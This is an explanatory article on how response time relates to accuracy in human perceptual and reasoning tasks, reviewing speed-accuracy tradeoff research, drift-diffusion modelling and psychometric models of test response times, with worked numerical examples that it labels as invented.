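# Do very fast and very slow answers both do worse in reasoning tasks?

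## What the question asks and how time and accuracy are compared

Response time is the time from the appearance of a problem to the recorded answer. Psychologists have measured it since the nineteenth century, at first to estimate how long the steps of a mental act take, and later alongside accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. When people work at their own pace, accuracy often follows an inverted U as response time increases: the quickest answers are frequently wrong, answers of medium speed are mostly right, and accuracy drops again among the slowest. De Boeck and Jeon (2019), in *An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests*, describe this shape in test data. The question is whether it holds widely, from choices that take a fraction of a second to problems that take minutes. If it does, the cause may differ from task to task.

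Response time includes the time spent reading the problem and pressing the key, and it may include time when the person wasn't thinking about the problem. Accuracy here means the share of answers that are correct, so it can't be measured from a single answer. To plot accuracy against time, a researcher sorts many answers into groups by how long they took and calculates the share correct in each group. The curve therefore depends on whose answers, to which problems, fall in each group.

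### The speed–accuracy tradeoff

The speed–accuracy tradeoff is the loss of accuracy when the same person has to answer the same kind of problem faster. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) traces the first demonstrations to 1899, when R. S. Woodworth, and separately Martin and Müller, showed that the accuracy of a movement varies with its speed. In 1911 Henmon studied choices, showing people two lines of slightly different length and asking which was longer, or which was shorter. Henmon sorted the answers by response time, computed the accuracy of each group, and found an orderly relation between response time and accuracy.

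Garrett hypothesized in a 1922 dissertation that a judgment should "grow in accuracy with the increase in time taken to make it". According to Swensson's *The Elusive Tradeoff* (1968), Garrett used a metronome to control how fast people made perceptual judgments, and accuracy fell at the faster rates. Not everyone followed this pattern, and in an extract from the dissertation reproduced by the bookseller Alibris, Garrett sorts the people who judged lifted weights into the impulsive, who did best at the faster rates, the cautious, who did best at the slower ones, and the indifferent.

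Heitz treats Garrett's work as a replication of Henmon's, but Garrett's use of a metronome makes a large difference. Henmon's participants chose when to answer, which is called chosen time here. Garrett's had imposed time, which is set from outside by a deadline, a delay or an instruction. Experimenters have since imposed time in many ways, such as telling people to hurry, paying them for quick answers, sounding a signal at which they must respond, or marking every answer after a deadline as too late. The choice of method affects the results. *Not all Speed-Accuracy Trade-Off Manipulations Have the Same Psychological Effect* (Katsimpokis, Hawkins and van Maanen, 2020) compared cues that stress speed or accuracy with the presence or absence of a deadline, and found that the two produced different tradeoff curves.

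Still, the general form is fairly regular. Pew (1969), in *The Speed-Accuracy Operating Characteristic*, gathered results from several experiments that pushed people towards speed or accuracy and plotted the odds of a correct answer, meaning the number of correct answers for each wrong one. The logarithm of the odds rose roughly in a straight line with response time *t*:

log(odds correct) = *a* + *b* × *t*

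Under this rule, each equal addition of time multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. Suppose a fixed amount of extra time raises the odds tenfold. If the odds start at 1 to 1, accuracy rises from 50% to about 91%. Adding the same amount of time again raises it only to about 99%. Accuracy therefore climbs steeply at first and then flattens as it approaches 100%.

That curve never turns downward, so the tradeoff can explain why hurried answers are poor, but not why very slow answers would be too. Pew's plots do not show what happens at long times, because they cover reaction times of well under a second, and Pew limited some of the data to the range in which accuracy was still changing.

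### The conditional accuracy function

Psychologists now call Henmon's kind of analysis a conditional accuracy function, which measures accuracy separately at each response time. Its pattern can differ sharply from the speed-accuracy tradeoff in the same experiment. Heitz shows this with simulated data for three deadlines, at 225, 325 and 425 milliseconds, with average accuracy set at 50%, 70% and 90%. Average accuracy rises with longer deadlines, but within any one deadline the conditional accuracy function can rise, stay flat or fall. It rises if wrong answers are on average faster than correct ones and falls if they are slower.

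A little arithmetic shows why. For answers given at time *t*,

odds correct at *t* = overall odds correct × (share of correct answers given at *t* ÷ share of wrong answers given at *t*)

If a person answers 80% of questions correctly, the odds of a correct answer are 4 to 1. If a very short response time is twice as common among that person's wrong answers as among the correct ones, the odds at that time drop to 2 to 1, or 67% correct. The same holds for a very long response time. Accuracy plotted against response time therefore forms an inverted U whenever wrong answers are concentrated at both ends of the range and correct answers in the middle. Quite different mental processes could produce these distributions of response times.

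### Four comparisons

"Slow answers are worse" can mean four different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. It can mean that slower people are less accurate, that people are less accurate on problems that take longer, that a person is less accurate when they answer unusually slowly for them, or that people do worse when given more time.

Comparisons between people are the easiest to make. Mutak and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modeling the Intraindividual Relation of Ability and Speed within a Test* that when people keep a steady speed across a test, the test usually reveals only one level of speed and one level of ability for each of them. Slower people are more accurate in some studies and less accurate in others. In *Individual differences in speed–accuracy trade-off influence social decision-making in dyads* (2025), participants deciding alone took 2.27 seconds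 on average, and the slower ones were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.57. In *Are Faster Participants Always Faster?* (2024), a study of picture naming, the faster participants tended to be more accurate, with or without time pressure.

In De Boeck and Jeon's account of models of choice, people differ in efficiency, which makes their answers faster and more often correct, and in caution, which makes their answers slower and more often correct. This suggests that slower people will be more accurate in a group whose members differ mostly in caution, and faster people will be more accurate in a group whose members differ mostly in efficiency.

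*On dueling multi-act arithmetic* (2025), an arithmetic experiment, found that competing in a duel made people faster and slightly more error-prone, as the tradeoff would predict. But in the same data, slower people in the duel made more errors than faster ones. Response time and errors had a correlation of 0.43 on easy problems and 0.25 on hard ones. When people worked alone, the correlations were close to zero.

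Comparing answers across problems is difficult because harder problems usually take longer and also produce more errors. Slow answers therefore come disproportionately from problems that people were likely to get wrong anyway. Henmon had found that people take longer to compare two lines when the difference is harder to see. In *Speed and accuracy in comparative judgments of line length* (1971), Link and Tindall imposed a deadline on this task. Response time was then the same at every level of difficulty, but accuracy was lower for the harder pairs, so difficulty appeared as errors instead of extra time.

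A pooled comparison, one that mixes different people and problems, can turn this into an inverted U that doesn't hold for any individual. The invented figures below are for a test with one easy item and one hard item, each with four answer options. Each row covers 100 answers. The guesses come from people who answered before they could have worked on the item.

| Invented answers | Response time | Correct |
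|---|---:|---:|
| Guesses on either item | 5 s | 25% |
| Easy item, quicker answers | 15 s | 85% |
| Easy item, slower answers | 25 s | 90% |
| Hard item, quicker answers | 50 s | 40% |
| Hard item, slower answers | 70 s | 50% |

When these 500 answers are grouped by time alone, accuracy forms a clear inverted U: 25% in the fast group, 87.5% in the middle group (15 and 25 seconds) and 45% in the slow group (50 and 70 seconds). But slower answers were more accurate than quicker ones within each item, by 5 percentage points on the easy item and 10 on the hard one. The drop from the middle group to the slow group comes entirely from the switch from an easy item to a hard one. The hard item's results therefore don't support telling test-takers to stop after 25 seconds, although someone who saw only the pooled curve might give that advice. The rise from the fast group to the middle group is also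 largely an artefact, because most of it is the gap between people who guessed and people who tried.

The usual remedy is to use residual response time, which is how much longer or shorter an answer took than expected for that person on that problem. Suppose an item takes most people 40 seconds, and one person is generally 25% slower than most. The expected time is 50 seconds, so an answer after 65 seconds is 30% slower than expected. *Conditional Dependence between Response Time and Accuracy* (Bolsinova, Tijmstra and colleagues, 2017) uses a standard model in which the logarithm of the expected time is the item's time demand minus the person's speed, and the chance of success depends on the person's ability minus the item's difficulty. Researchers then examine whatever link between time and accuracy remains after accounting for these differences between people and items. In the invented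 table, leaving out the guesses, answers slower than their item's average are 70% correct and faster ones are 62.5% correct, so accuracy no longer falls with time.

Residual response time adjusts for a problem's average difficulty, but not for its difficulty for a particular person. A student who skipped a chapter will be slow and often wrong on the question about it, however easy others find it. Bolsinova and colleagues note that this is statistically indistinguishable from a change in how the student works during the test. Such changes can make slower answers better, if people become more careful on some items, or worse, if they lose concentration. A residual curve that turns downward could therefore come from lost concentration, gaps in knowledge, or both.

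Only a comparison between randomly assigned time conditions deals with all of these problems at once, because chance makes the groups similar in ability, knowledge and concentration before the task begins. *Between-subjects speed-accuracy trade-off for a random dot motion task* used a design of this general kind, with 400 people in eleven groups. Most groups had average deadlines between 200 and 2,500 milliseconds, and accuracy rose as the deadlines lengthened. The accuracy figures exclude trials that people missed, which matters when a short deadline makes them miss many.

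Deadlines are also limited because they can only reduce the time people spend thinking. To test whether long thinking does harm, an experimenter has to keep people working on a problem past the point where they would have stopped, by imposing a delay or telling them to continue.

### Prediction and cause

Whether response time predicts accuracy is a different question from whether taking more or less time changes accuracy. De Boeck, Chen and Davison examined both in *Spontaneous and imposed speed of cognitive test responses* (2017), using a cognitive test that people took either with a time limit on each item or without one. The limits lowered accuracy, as the speed-accuracy tradeoff predicts. Within each condition, however, faster answers were more accurate, by an amount that varied from item to item.

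De Boeck and colleagues attribute the second result to ups and downs in mental capacity during the test. When a person is working well, they suggest, answers are both faster and more often right. The experiment varied the time limits, not people's capacity, so this is an interpretation, but it fits the pattern. If a slow answer results from poor concentration, a shorter time limit will not restore it. A curve of accuracy against the times people chose therefore doesn't establish how long they should take.

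When people choose how long to spend on a problem, their time depends partly on how the problem is going. They stop when they reach some level of evidence or confidence, called their stopping criterion, and they reach it early on a problem they understand. A long response time may then mean that the evidence was slow to arrive, or that the person set a high criterion and checked the work. Slow evidence would make slow answers less accurate than average, while a high criterion would make them more accurate. In either case, response time can still be a useful warning sign, and a teacher might reasonably double-check a pupil's slowest answers without telling the pupil to hurry.

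### Intuitive and deliberate thinking

Several studies of response time test a distinction between intuitive and deliberate thinking. Intuitive thinking is fast and largely automatic, as in recalling a familiar fact. Deliberate thinking is slower and proceeds in steps that the person controls. Bolsinova and colleagues give the example of 1400 − 797, which one person may solve with a mental shortcut and another by column subtraction on paper. Their response times differ because they use different methods, even if both work at the same pace.

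Under this distinction, the relation between time and accuracy depends on whether intuition gives the right answer. When it does, quick answers should be accurate, and slow ones may come from people who had to fall back on a harder method. When intuition gives a tempting wrong answer, quick answers should be inaccurate. De Boeck and Jeon find that much of the test evidence is compatible with two kinds of processing, which they say could equally be the ends of a continuum. They also list other explanations for the same data, including wavering attention and guessing on difficult items.

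## Fast errors and slow errors in quick perceptual choices

Choices that take about a second are useful for studying why some errors are fast and others slow, because one person can make thousands of such choices at a single level of difficulty. In the moving-dots task, some of the dots on a screen move together to the left or right while the rest jump about at random, and the person presses a key to report the common direction. The share of dots that move together is called the coherence, and the task gets harder as it shrinks. In another common task, the person decides whether a string of letters is a word. Comparing one person's answers at a single coherence removes most of the mixing of people and difficulty levels that distorts a pooled comparison.

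### The drift-diffusion model

In the drift-diffusion model, noisy evidence adds up until it reaches one of two bounds, and the person gives the answer assigned to that bound. The drift, *v*, is the average rate at which evidence moves towards the correct answer, and it is higher when the dots are easier to read. The bounds lie at +*a* for the correct answer and −*a* for the wrong one, so *a* is the person's stopping criterion. Evidence starts at 0, and in each short interval *dt* it changes by *v* × *dt* plus a random amount with mean zero and variance *dt*, which sets the noise at 1. The decision time is the time the evidence takes to reach a bound, and it is a little shorter than the response time.

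Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, trace the underlying mathematics to Abraham Wald, who solved it in 1947 as a problem of testing hypotheses, and credit Stone with bringing it into psychology in 1960. Two formulas describe the simplest version:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*av*))

mean decision time = (*a*/*v*) × tanh(*av*)

Here tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. With a drift of 1 and bounds at ±0.5, accuracy is 73% and the mean decision time is 0.23 seconds. Moving the bounds out to ±1 gives 88% and 0.76 seconds, and ±2 gives 98% and 1.93 seconds. This is the speed–accuracy tradeoff, with the usual diminishing returns. A harder problem has a lower drift. If the bounds stay at ±1 and the drift halves to 0.5, accuracy drops to 73% and the mean decision time rises to 0.92 seconds.

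Within each of these settings, slow answers are no more accurate than fast ones, even though they rest on more evidence. For any path of evidence that first reaches +*a* at, say, 0.8 seconds, there is a mirror-image path that first reaches −*a* at the same moment. Since the drift favours the correct side, the original path is more likely than its mirror image, by a factor of exp(2*av*). That factor depends on the drift and on where the two paths end, but not on how long they took. With *a* and *v* both at 1, there are about 7.4 correct answers for each wrong one at every response time, so the conditional accuracy function is flat at 88%.

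Fudenberg and colleagues describe this as two effects that cancel exactly. A person who stops later has seen more evidence, which should help. But people stop early when the evidence happens to be strong, so those who stop late are the ones whose evidence was weak or contradictory.

### Where fast errors and slow errors come from

Real errors are seldom spread so evenly. To account for this, modellers first let the drift vary from trial to trial, which produces slow errors, and later let the starting point vary as well, which produces fast errors (Rafiei and Rahnev, 2021, *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model*).

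The starting point varies if the person leans towards one answer before the dots appear. The person doesn't yet know which answer is correct, so the lean helps on some trials and hurts on others. Suppose the drift is 1, the bounds are at ±1, and evidence starts at +0.5 on half the trials and −0.5 on the rest. About 92% of the errors then come from the trials that start at −0.5. Evidence on those trials starts close to the wrong bound, so it reaches that bound quickly. Across all trials, errors take 0.46 seconds on average, against 0.65 for correct answers. Guesses have a similar effect. If someone occasionally presses a key before taking in the dots, those answers will all be fast and about half of them will be wrong.

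Variable drift has the opposite effect, making errors slower on average than correct answers. In an example with the bounds still at ±1 and the start midway between them, the drift is 2 on half the trials and 0.5 on the rest, perhaps because attention varies. The strong-drift trials are 98% correct and take 0.48 seconds on average, while the weak-drift trials are 73% correct and take 0.92 seconds. The weak-drift trials produce 94% of the errors, so across all trials, correct answers average about 0.67 seconds and errors about 0.90. Accuracy therefore falls as response time increases, even though it is constant within each kind of trial. Mixing easy and hard items produces the same pattern, but here the difficulty varies within one person and isn't visible on the screen.

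Accuracy at four decision times, calculated from the model with bounds at ±1, looks like this:

| Drift | Starting point | 0.25 s | 0.5 s | 1 s | 2 s |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | midway | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | +0.5 or −0.5 | 75% | 83% | 87% | 88% |
| 2 or 0.5 | midway | 90% | 87% | 82% | 75% |
| 2 or 0.5 | +0.5 or −0.5 | 79% | 85% | 83% | 76% |

When both the drift and the starting point vary, accuracy follows an inverted U, highest at intermediate response times. Bad starting points lower accuracy among the quickest answers, and weak drift lowers it among the slowest. In the bottom row of the table, correct answers take 0.57 seconds on average and errors take 0.56, so a researcher who compared only these averages would miss the pattern and conclude that time and accuracy were unrelated.

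It is hard to infer the cause of a curve from its shape. In *Different Forms of Variability Could Explain a Difference Between Human and Rat Decision Making*, Nguyen and Reinagel (2022) simulated the model over a range of settings. Errors were faster than correct answers only if the starting point varied, and slower only if the drift varied. When both varied, the two effects offset each other, so many combinations gave the same difference in average times. The variation needn't be random. A steady preference for the right-hand key produces fast errors if it shifts the starting point and slow errors if it makes rightward motion easier to read. A habit of favouring whichever side was rewarded on the previous trial can produce the same effects, without creating an overall preference for either side that would reveal it.

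### Bounds that fall with time

Slow errors can also arise when the person settles for less evidence as time passes. Let *b*(*t*) be the height of the bounds at time *t*. The mirror-image argument still holds, with *b*(*t*) in place of *a*:

accuracy at time *t* = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*v* × *b*(*t*)))

With a drift of 1, accuracy is 88% for answers given while the bound is at 1 and 73% for answers given once it has fallen to 0.5. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that, for a fixed drift and symmetric bounds, accuracy falls with time exactly when the bounds fall, rises when they rise, and is flat when they are flat. If the drift varies between trials with the bell-shaped distribution around zero that they assume, the bounds would have to rise to keep accuracy level.

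Lower accuracy among late answers doesn't mean that the extra time did harm. Of the people who stop when the bound has fallen to 0.5, 73% are right. If an experimenter made them watch the dots for one more second and then choose whichever side the evidence favoured, 87% would be right. They stopped because they were no longer willing to wait.

Whether that is a mistake depends on what is lost by waiting. Fudenberg and colleagues work out the best policy for someone who loses a fixed amount of reward for each unit of time and wants to keep as much as possible. If the person knows how far apart the two options are, but not which is better, the amount of evidence they should require before choosing stays constant. Evidence near zero after a long wait is then due to chance, and the person is in the same position as at the start. But if the person doesn't know the size of the difference, evidence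 near zero after a long wait suggests that the options are almost equal, so there is little to gain from waiting longer. The amount of evidence they should require then goes to zero, eventually in proportion to 1/*t*. It needn't fall at every moment, so accuracy on a single repeated choice may rise with time for a while. But averaged over all the choices the person expects to meet, accuracy never rises with time, as long as those expectations are correct.

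Part of this result depends on the kind of choice Fudenberg and colleagues considered, a choice between goods. Someone who picks the slightly worse of two similar snacks loses almost nothing. But when people judge faint dots or take a test, a wrong answer to a hard question is usually as bad as a wrong answer to an easy one. Fudenberg and colleagues discuss earlier work by Bather and by Drugowitsch and colleagues on this second situation, in which the stakes are known and the strength of the evidence isn't. The bounds still fall to zero, because a long wait without an answer suggests that waiting longer will teach the person little, but they fall more slowly, in proportion to 1/√*t*. There is therefore still a reason to accept less evidence as time passes on a test, but it is weaker.

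A deadline is another reason to lower the bounds, since a late answer may be worth nothing. Katsimpokis and colleagues fitted versions of the model to data from three experiments with 24 people each. When told to be accurate, people judging moving dots averaged 784 milliseconds and 89% correct without a deadline. With the same instructions and a deadline of 1.35 seconds, they averaged 564 milliseconds and 84% correct, so they sped up far more than the deadline required. In the fitted models, deadlines made the bounds fall faster, while instructions to hurry made them start lower. The best version in all three experiments had both falling bounds and a drift that varied between trials, and removing the variation in drift made the fit much worse. Falling bounds are therefore probably only part of the explanation for slow errors.

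### Problems too hard to be worth the time

*Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* (Gonçalves, 2024) assumes, unlike the models so far, that people can see how hard a problem is in advance and choose their bounds to suit. A problem is more complex when its ratio of drift to noise is lower. In this model, accuracy falls steadily as complexity rises, but average response time first rises and then falls. People answer very simple problems quickly because the evidence comes quickly. On very complex problems, the evidence comes so slowly that collecting it isn't worth the time, and the best policy is to guess almost at once.

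Some figures make this concrete. Suppose each second of thought costs a tenth of the reward for a correct answer, and the two answers are equally likely at the outset. The best policy then gives these results:

| Drift | Mean decision time | Correct |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.52 s | 99% |
| 0.7 | 1.36 s | 86% |
| 0.5 | 1.15 s | 75% |
| 0.1 | 0.06 s | 51% |

People take longest on problems of middling difficulty, and they get most of them right. They answer quickly when a problem is either trivial or hopeless, so a teacher can't tell from a fast answer alone which it was for that pupil. Gonçalves draws a similar conclusion about ability. In the model, more able people, who find mental effort easier, are always more accurate, but they are faster than others on simple problems and slower on very complex ones.

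If people recognise a hopeless problem early and give up, they will make fast errors that have nothing to do with carelessness. This is also a reason to doubt the assumption behind the simple mixture of easy and hard items, that slow answers always come from the hardest problems. But Gonçalves acknowledges that people often find out a problem is hopeless only by working on it. In that case they will spend some time before giving up, and their errors will be slow.

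### What the measured curves look like

Shevinsky and Reinagel (2019), in *The Interaction Between Elapsed Time and Decision Accuracy*, gave the moving-dots task to people and rats on the same equipment. There was no deadline, and the median response time was about a second in both species. They fitted a straight line to accuracy against response time within each stretch of stable performance, using trials of similar difficulty. In people, the average slope was −0.16 over 66 stretches from 48 people, so slower answers were less accurate. In rats, it was +0.16 over 53 stretches from 11 rats, so slower answers were more accurate. The slopes varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.18 in people and 0.14 in rats, and some people were more accurate when they answered more slowly.

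The rat results show that the task itself doesn't make slower answers less accurate. Earlier experiments also suggested this. Reinagel (2013), in *Speed and Accuracy of Visual Motion Discrimination by Rats*, found that rats' errors were faster than their correct answers when motion strength was constant. Reinagel and Clark (2012), in *Speed and Accuracy of Static Image Discrimination by Rats*, trained twelve rats to tell a photograph of a flashlight from one of a paintbrush. Accuracy rose with response times from 500 to 1,200 milliseconds, then levelled off below 100%. Reinagel and Clark warn that attention or motivation could have affected both response time and accuracy.

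Shevinsky and Reinagel also use their results to argue against one explanation of slow errors, that people lower their bounds because they don't know how hard each trial will be. If that were the cause, accuracy should not fall with slower answers when every trial has the same coherence. They report that it falls just as commonly in that condition, but the evidence is thin. They had only seven such stretches from people, with an average slope of −0.08. When they left out people with a preference for one side, the remaining five averaged −0.02. The 74 stretches with mixed coherence averaged −0.15. If anything, this difference favors the explanation they argue against, though seven stretches can't settle it.

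The same people's errors can be faster or slower than their correct answers, depending on time pressure. Rafiei and Rahnev had 20 people judge the tilt of a striped patch that appeared for 33 milliseconds, 5,000 times each, and varied the penalty for slow answers. Their main analysis excluded five people who never became fast enough under the strongest pressure. Errors were 38 milliseconds faster than correct answers under a fairly heavy penalty and 51 milliseconds slower with no pressure. The drift-diffusion model can roughly explain this reversal, because an early lean matters most when the bounds are close together and differences in drift have more effect when they are far apart. But under the most extreme pressure, with accuracy close to chance, the difference shrank to 13 milliseconds, and a model in which time pressure moved only the bounds could not reproduce the whole pattern. The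 fit was still imperfect when every part of the model could change with the pressure.

Detecting an inverted U takes a conditional accuracy function, because a straight line or a difference between two averages can't show one. Researchers usually compute this function in bins of response time, and *Fast and slow errors* (van Maanen, Katsimpokis and van Campen, 2018) identifies three problems with doing so. First, the result depends on the number of bins. Suppose that in 1,000 answers the fastest 50 are guesses at 50% accuracy and the rest are 90% correct. The first bin shows 50% accuracy with twenty equal bins, 70% with ten and 82% with four, so the same guesses can look like a collapse in accuracy or a slight dip. Second, the result depends on where the bin edges are. If two conditions differ in overall speed but share the same edges, the first bin will hold many answers from one and few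 from the other, and the proportions of fast errors may seem to differ for that reason alone. Third, standard tests treat the accuracy in a bin as a quantity that could take any value, which can produce impossible results such as a confidence interval from 90% to 103%.

As a replacement, van Maanen and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the individual answers. In slightly different notation from theirs, it is

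log(odds correct) = *h* − *f*/(*t* − *d*) − *s* × (*t* − *d*)

where *t* is response time and *d* is the shortest possible one. The number *h* sets the overall level, *f* sets how far accuracy drops among the fastest answers, and *s* sets how steeply it declines among the slowest. If *f* and *s* are both above zero the curve is an inverted U, with its peak at *t* = *d* + √(*f*/*s*).

They tried it on three existing data sets. In a word-or-not task, 17 people gave 960 answers under instructions to be accurate and 960 under instructions to be fast. Hurrying lowered overall accuracy and added fast errors, but had no clear effect on the decline in accuracy among slow answers. In the second data set, ten people did a Simon task, in which they pressed a left or right key for the colour of a circle and tried to ignore which side of the screen it was on. They made many more fast errors when the circle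 was on the side opposite the correct key, presumably because its position had already set the wrong hand moving. In the third, 20 people judged a display that built up either slowly or quickly. A curve with a decline among slow answers but no fast errors was the better choice in 92.5% of cases.

van Maanen and colleagues call a rise followed by a drop the most typical pattern in practice, and they base their settings on 750 sets of answers from perceptual, memory and Simon tasks. That isn't a count of 750 inverted Us. They recommend keeping *f* and *s* from going below zero, and under that rule accuracy can never fall first and rise later. Random scatter around a flat line will also tend to come out as a slight inverted U. Their comparison with a simpler curve, as in the third data set, is a better test of whether either end really drops.

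### From one second to several minutes

Measuring how accuracy changes with speed depends largely on repetition. With 200 simulated answers per data set, van Maanen and colleagues recovered the steepness of the late decline well (a correlation of 0.89 between the true and estimated values) but the drop among fast answers much less well (0.53). Researchers can't usefully give a person the same logic problem 200 times, because the person remembers the answer after the first time. Studies of longer reasoning therefore have to combine different problems or different people, which the moving-dots task was chosen to avoid.

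Reasoning tasks also differ in how evidence builds up. Moving dots supply fresh information for as long as the person looks, and the errors come from noise that more looking would average out. Someone stuck on a proof may make no progress in another five minutes, or may suddenly see the trick that solves it. They can also switch methods, which the model can't represent because its drift stays constant throughout a trial. Nor can the dots experiments show what happens when work stalls, because Shevinsky and Reinagel routinely excluded responses slower than three seconds.

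In reasoning tasks, a misunderstanding can make the evidence favor the wrong answer. If the drift is −1, accuracy is 12% with bounds at ±1 and 2% with bounds at ±2, so more careful thought along the same lines makes a correct answer less likely. The model also allows only two answers, so a person who gives up on the dots and guesses is right half the time. On a problem with an open answer, a guess is almost always wrong, so giving up late would lower accuracy much more.

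## Five knowledge and reasoning tests, and a check on 29 data sets

Researchers who study ability and achievement tests collect many people's answers to many items, remove the differences between people and between items, and examine what remains. Chen, De Boeck and colleagues (2018), in *Curvilinear dependency of response accuracy on response time in cognitive tests*, did this with five tests. Three were academic achievement tests, which measure knowledge, and two measured perceptual and quantitative reasoning. In all five, accuracy rose fairly steeply as answers became slower, reached a peak, and then fell more gradually. The peak came earlier in the knowledge tests than in the reasoning tests.

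This is better evidence for an inverted U than a pooled comparison, because Chen and colleagues controlled for differences between people and between items. De Boeck and Jeon report that Chen's team used double-centring, which means subtracting the person's average time and the item's average time from each response time, then adding back the average for the whole test. If answers average 60 seconds over the whole test, 70 seconds on one item and 50 seconds for one person, that person's expected time on that item is 70 + 50 − 60 = 60 seconds, so an answer after 75 seconds is 15 seconds slow. After this adjustment, slow people and long items are no longer concentrated at the slow end of the curve.

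Some older models of test-taking leave no room for a fall in accuracy. Van der Linden (2009), in *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling*, reviews several, including one that Roskam proposed in 1987. It amounts to

odds correct = *t* × exp(*m* − *b*)

where *t* is response time, *m* is the person's mental speed and *b* is the item's difficulty. Doubling the time doubles the odds, so anyone can solve anything given long enough. In a later model by Wang and Hanson, accuracy levels off at a ceiling that depends on the person and the item, but it still never falls. De Boeck and Jeon accept that accuracy rises with the time people have available, but note that it often doesn't rise with the time they choose to take.

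### What ability and speed leave unexplained

Much of the later work starts from van der Linden's hierarchical model, which separates response time from speed. Suppose one person adds 375 and 229 in 9 seconds, and another adds 375, 229, 58 and 79 in 13 seconds. The second person took longer but may well have worked faster, because there was more to do. The longer sum is also hardly more difficult, since anyone who can add three-digit numbers can add two-digit ones. Van der Linden therefore gives each item both a difficulty and a time demand, and each person both an ability and a speed. In a simple version, the model has two equations:

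ln(response time) = *ξ* − *τ* + random variation

P(correct) = Φ(*αθ* + *β*)

Here *ξ* is the item's time demand and *τ* is the person's speed. The person's ability is *θ*, the item's easiness is *β*, and *α* measures how strongly success on the item depends on ability. The function Φ turns any number into a probability, so 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 84% and −1 becomes 16%.

The model is hierarchical because a second level describes how speed correlates with ability across people, and how difficulty correlates with time demand across items. In most of the tests van der Linden reviews, harder items took longer. This correlation was 0.65 in an arithmetic test for the American armed forces and 0.30 in an accountancy exam, but −0.33 in the quantitative part of a business-school admission test. The correlation between speed and ability varied more, from −0.65 to 0.30. Van der Linden suggests that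 able test-takers manage their time better, speeding up when the limit is tight and slowing down when they have time to spare. That would help explain why slower people are more accurate in some studies and less accurate in others.

Once the model accounts for ability, speed, difficulty and time demand, it contains no further link between time and accuracy. Van der Linden reasons that if a person's speed and ability stay constant through the test, only chance makes one answer a little slower than expected, and that has nothing to do with whether the answer is right. However, a link can easily appear in raw data. In his example, the response times of two unconnected students on the same 15 items rise and fall together only because some items took both of them longer.

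Researchers call any remaining link "conditional dependence". Van der Linden tested for it in the accountancy exam and found statistically detectable departures from the model, but the average shift was only 0.47 seconds on items that took about a minute. He considers this negligible. If larger departures appear, he would rather fix the test, for instance by relaxing a tight time limit, than complicate the model. But an average shift is a poor test for an inverted U, because fast errors and slow errors can offset each other.

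Other tests show more dependence. De Boeck and Jeon describe this dependence as a robust finding in low-stakes and high-stakes tests, among children and adults, and with open-ended and multiple-choice questions. Answers that are faster than expected are usually more accurate, although this pattern weakens or reverses on difficult items. Most of the studies they review tested only for a straight-line relation or compared the faster half of the answers with the slower half, so they would have missed an inverted U.

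### Fitting a curve to an arithmetic test

In *Modeling Nonlinear Conditional Dependence Between Response Time and Accuracy*, Bolsinova and Molenaar (2018) looked for such a curve in a Dutch arithmetic test with 38 items and 4,632 test-takers. The test was high-stakes, so most people had a reason to try.

Their measure of residual response time, *z*, is the difference between the logarithms of the actual and expected times, divided by the item's typical variation. Suppose an item takes a person of average speed 60 seconds, and one test-taker's speed is 0.2 above average on the logarithmic scale. The expected time is then about 49 seconds. If the typical variation is 0.4, an answer after 80 seconds has a *z* of about 1.2, which is slow but not extraordinary. In its simplest form, their curved model is

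P(correct) = Φ(*αθ* + *β*₀ + *β*₁*z* + *β*₂*z*²)

If *β*₁ and *β*₂ are both zero, time does not improve on the prediction from ability. If only *β*₂ is zero, accuracy rises or falls steadily with *z*. If *β*₂ is negative, accuracy follows an inverted U with its peak at *z* = −*β*₁/(2*β*₂). The full model also lets *α* change with *z*, because a very fast or very slow answer may reveal less about a person's ability than one given at ordinary speed.

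Bolsinova and Molenaar compared this model with three others. One had no conditional dependence, one allowed only a straight-line relation, and one divided the answers into five bands of *z* with separate accuracy levels. The curved model gave the best balance of fit and simplicity, and the model with no dependence gave the worst. They also fitted smooth curves without fixing the shape in advance. For 30 of the 38 items, the relation between time and accuracy departed from a straight line by more than expected by chance.

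A straight line fitted some of the individual items poorly. On two items, accuracy was highest near the expected time and lower on both sides. In the straight-line model, slower answers were more accurate on one of these items and less accurate on the other, but each result was true of only part of the curve. On another item, the straight line was almost flat, although the other methods showed a clear relation. Not every curved relation was an inverted U, since accuracy on the first item in the test rose steeply up to the expected time and then barely changed.

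Across items, *β*₂ averaged −0.09, with a plausible range from −0.15 to −0.03, so the typical item had a mild inverted U. The items varied widely around this average, with a variance of 0.03, so the average curve doesn't reliably predict the curve for any one item. Under the normal distribution that the model assumes, about three items in ten would curve the other way.

An invented item with the average curvature shows how large the effect is. Suppose a person of average ability has a 69% chance of answering correctly when they take the expected 60 seconds, *β*₁ is zero, and the typical variation in log time is 0.5.

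| Residual time *z* | Response time | Correct |
|---:|---:|---:|
| −2 | 22 s | 56% |
| −1 | 36 s | 66% |
| 0 | 60 s | 69% |
| 1 | 99 s | 66% |
| 2 | 163 s | 56% |

About two thirds of answers fall between 36 and 99 seconds, where accuracy changes by only 3 percentage points. The larger drops occur in the roughly 5% of answers with *z* below −2 or above 2.

The curve in the table is symmetrical in *z*. In seconds, it takes 38 seconds to rise from 56% to 69% and 103 seconds to fall back, but only because log time has been converted into seconds. The steep rise and slower fall that Chen and colleagues found therefore don't by themselves show that rushing does more harm than dawdling.

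Bolsinova and Molenaar warn that a poor model of response times can create a false dependence, because the model's errors end up in *z*. They also found that adding the curve barely changed test-takers' estimated abilities, which correlated above 0.988 between any two of the models. An examiner who only wants a score can ignore the curve, but it still matters for understanding how people reach their answers.

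### Why slow answers might be worse

Chen and colleagues don't think the simple principles of laboratory tasks easily explain their results. They suggest that people may switch strategies partway through a problem, or that their thinking may become less efficient as they tire. Both are more likely on test items than on split-second choices, because test items take long enough for these changes to happen.

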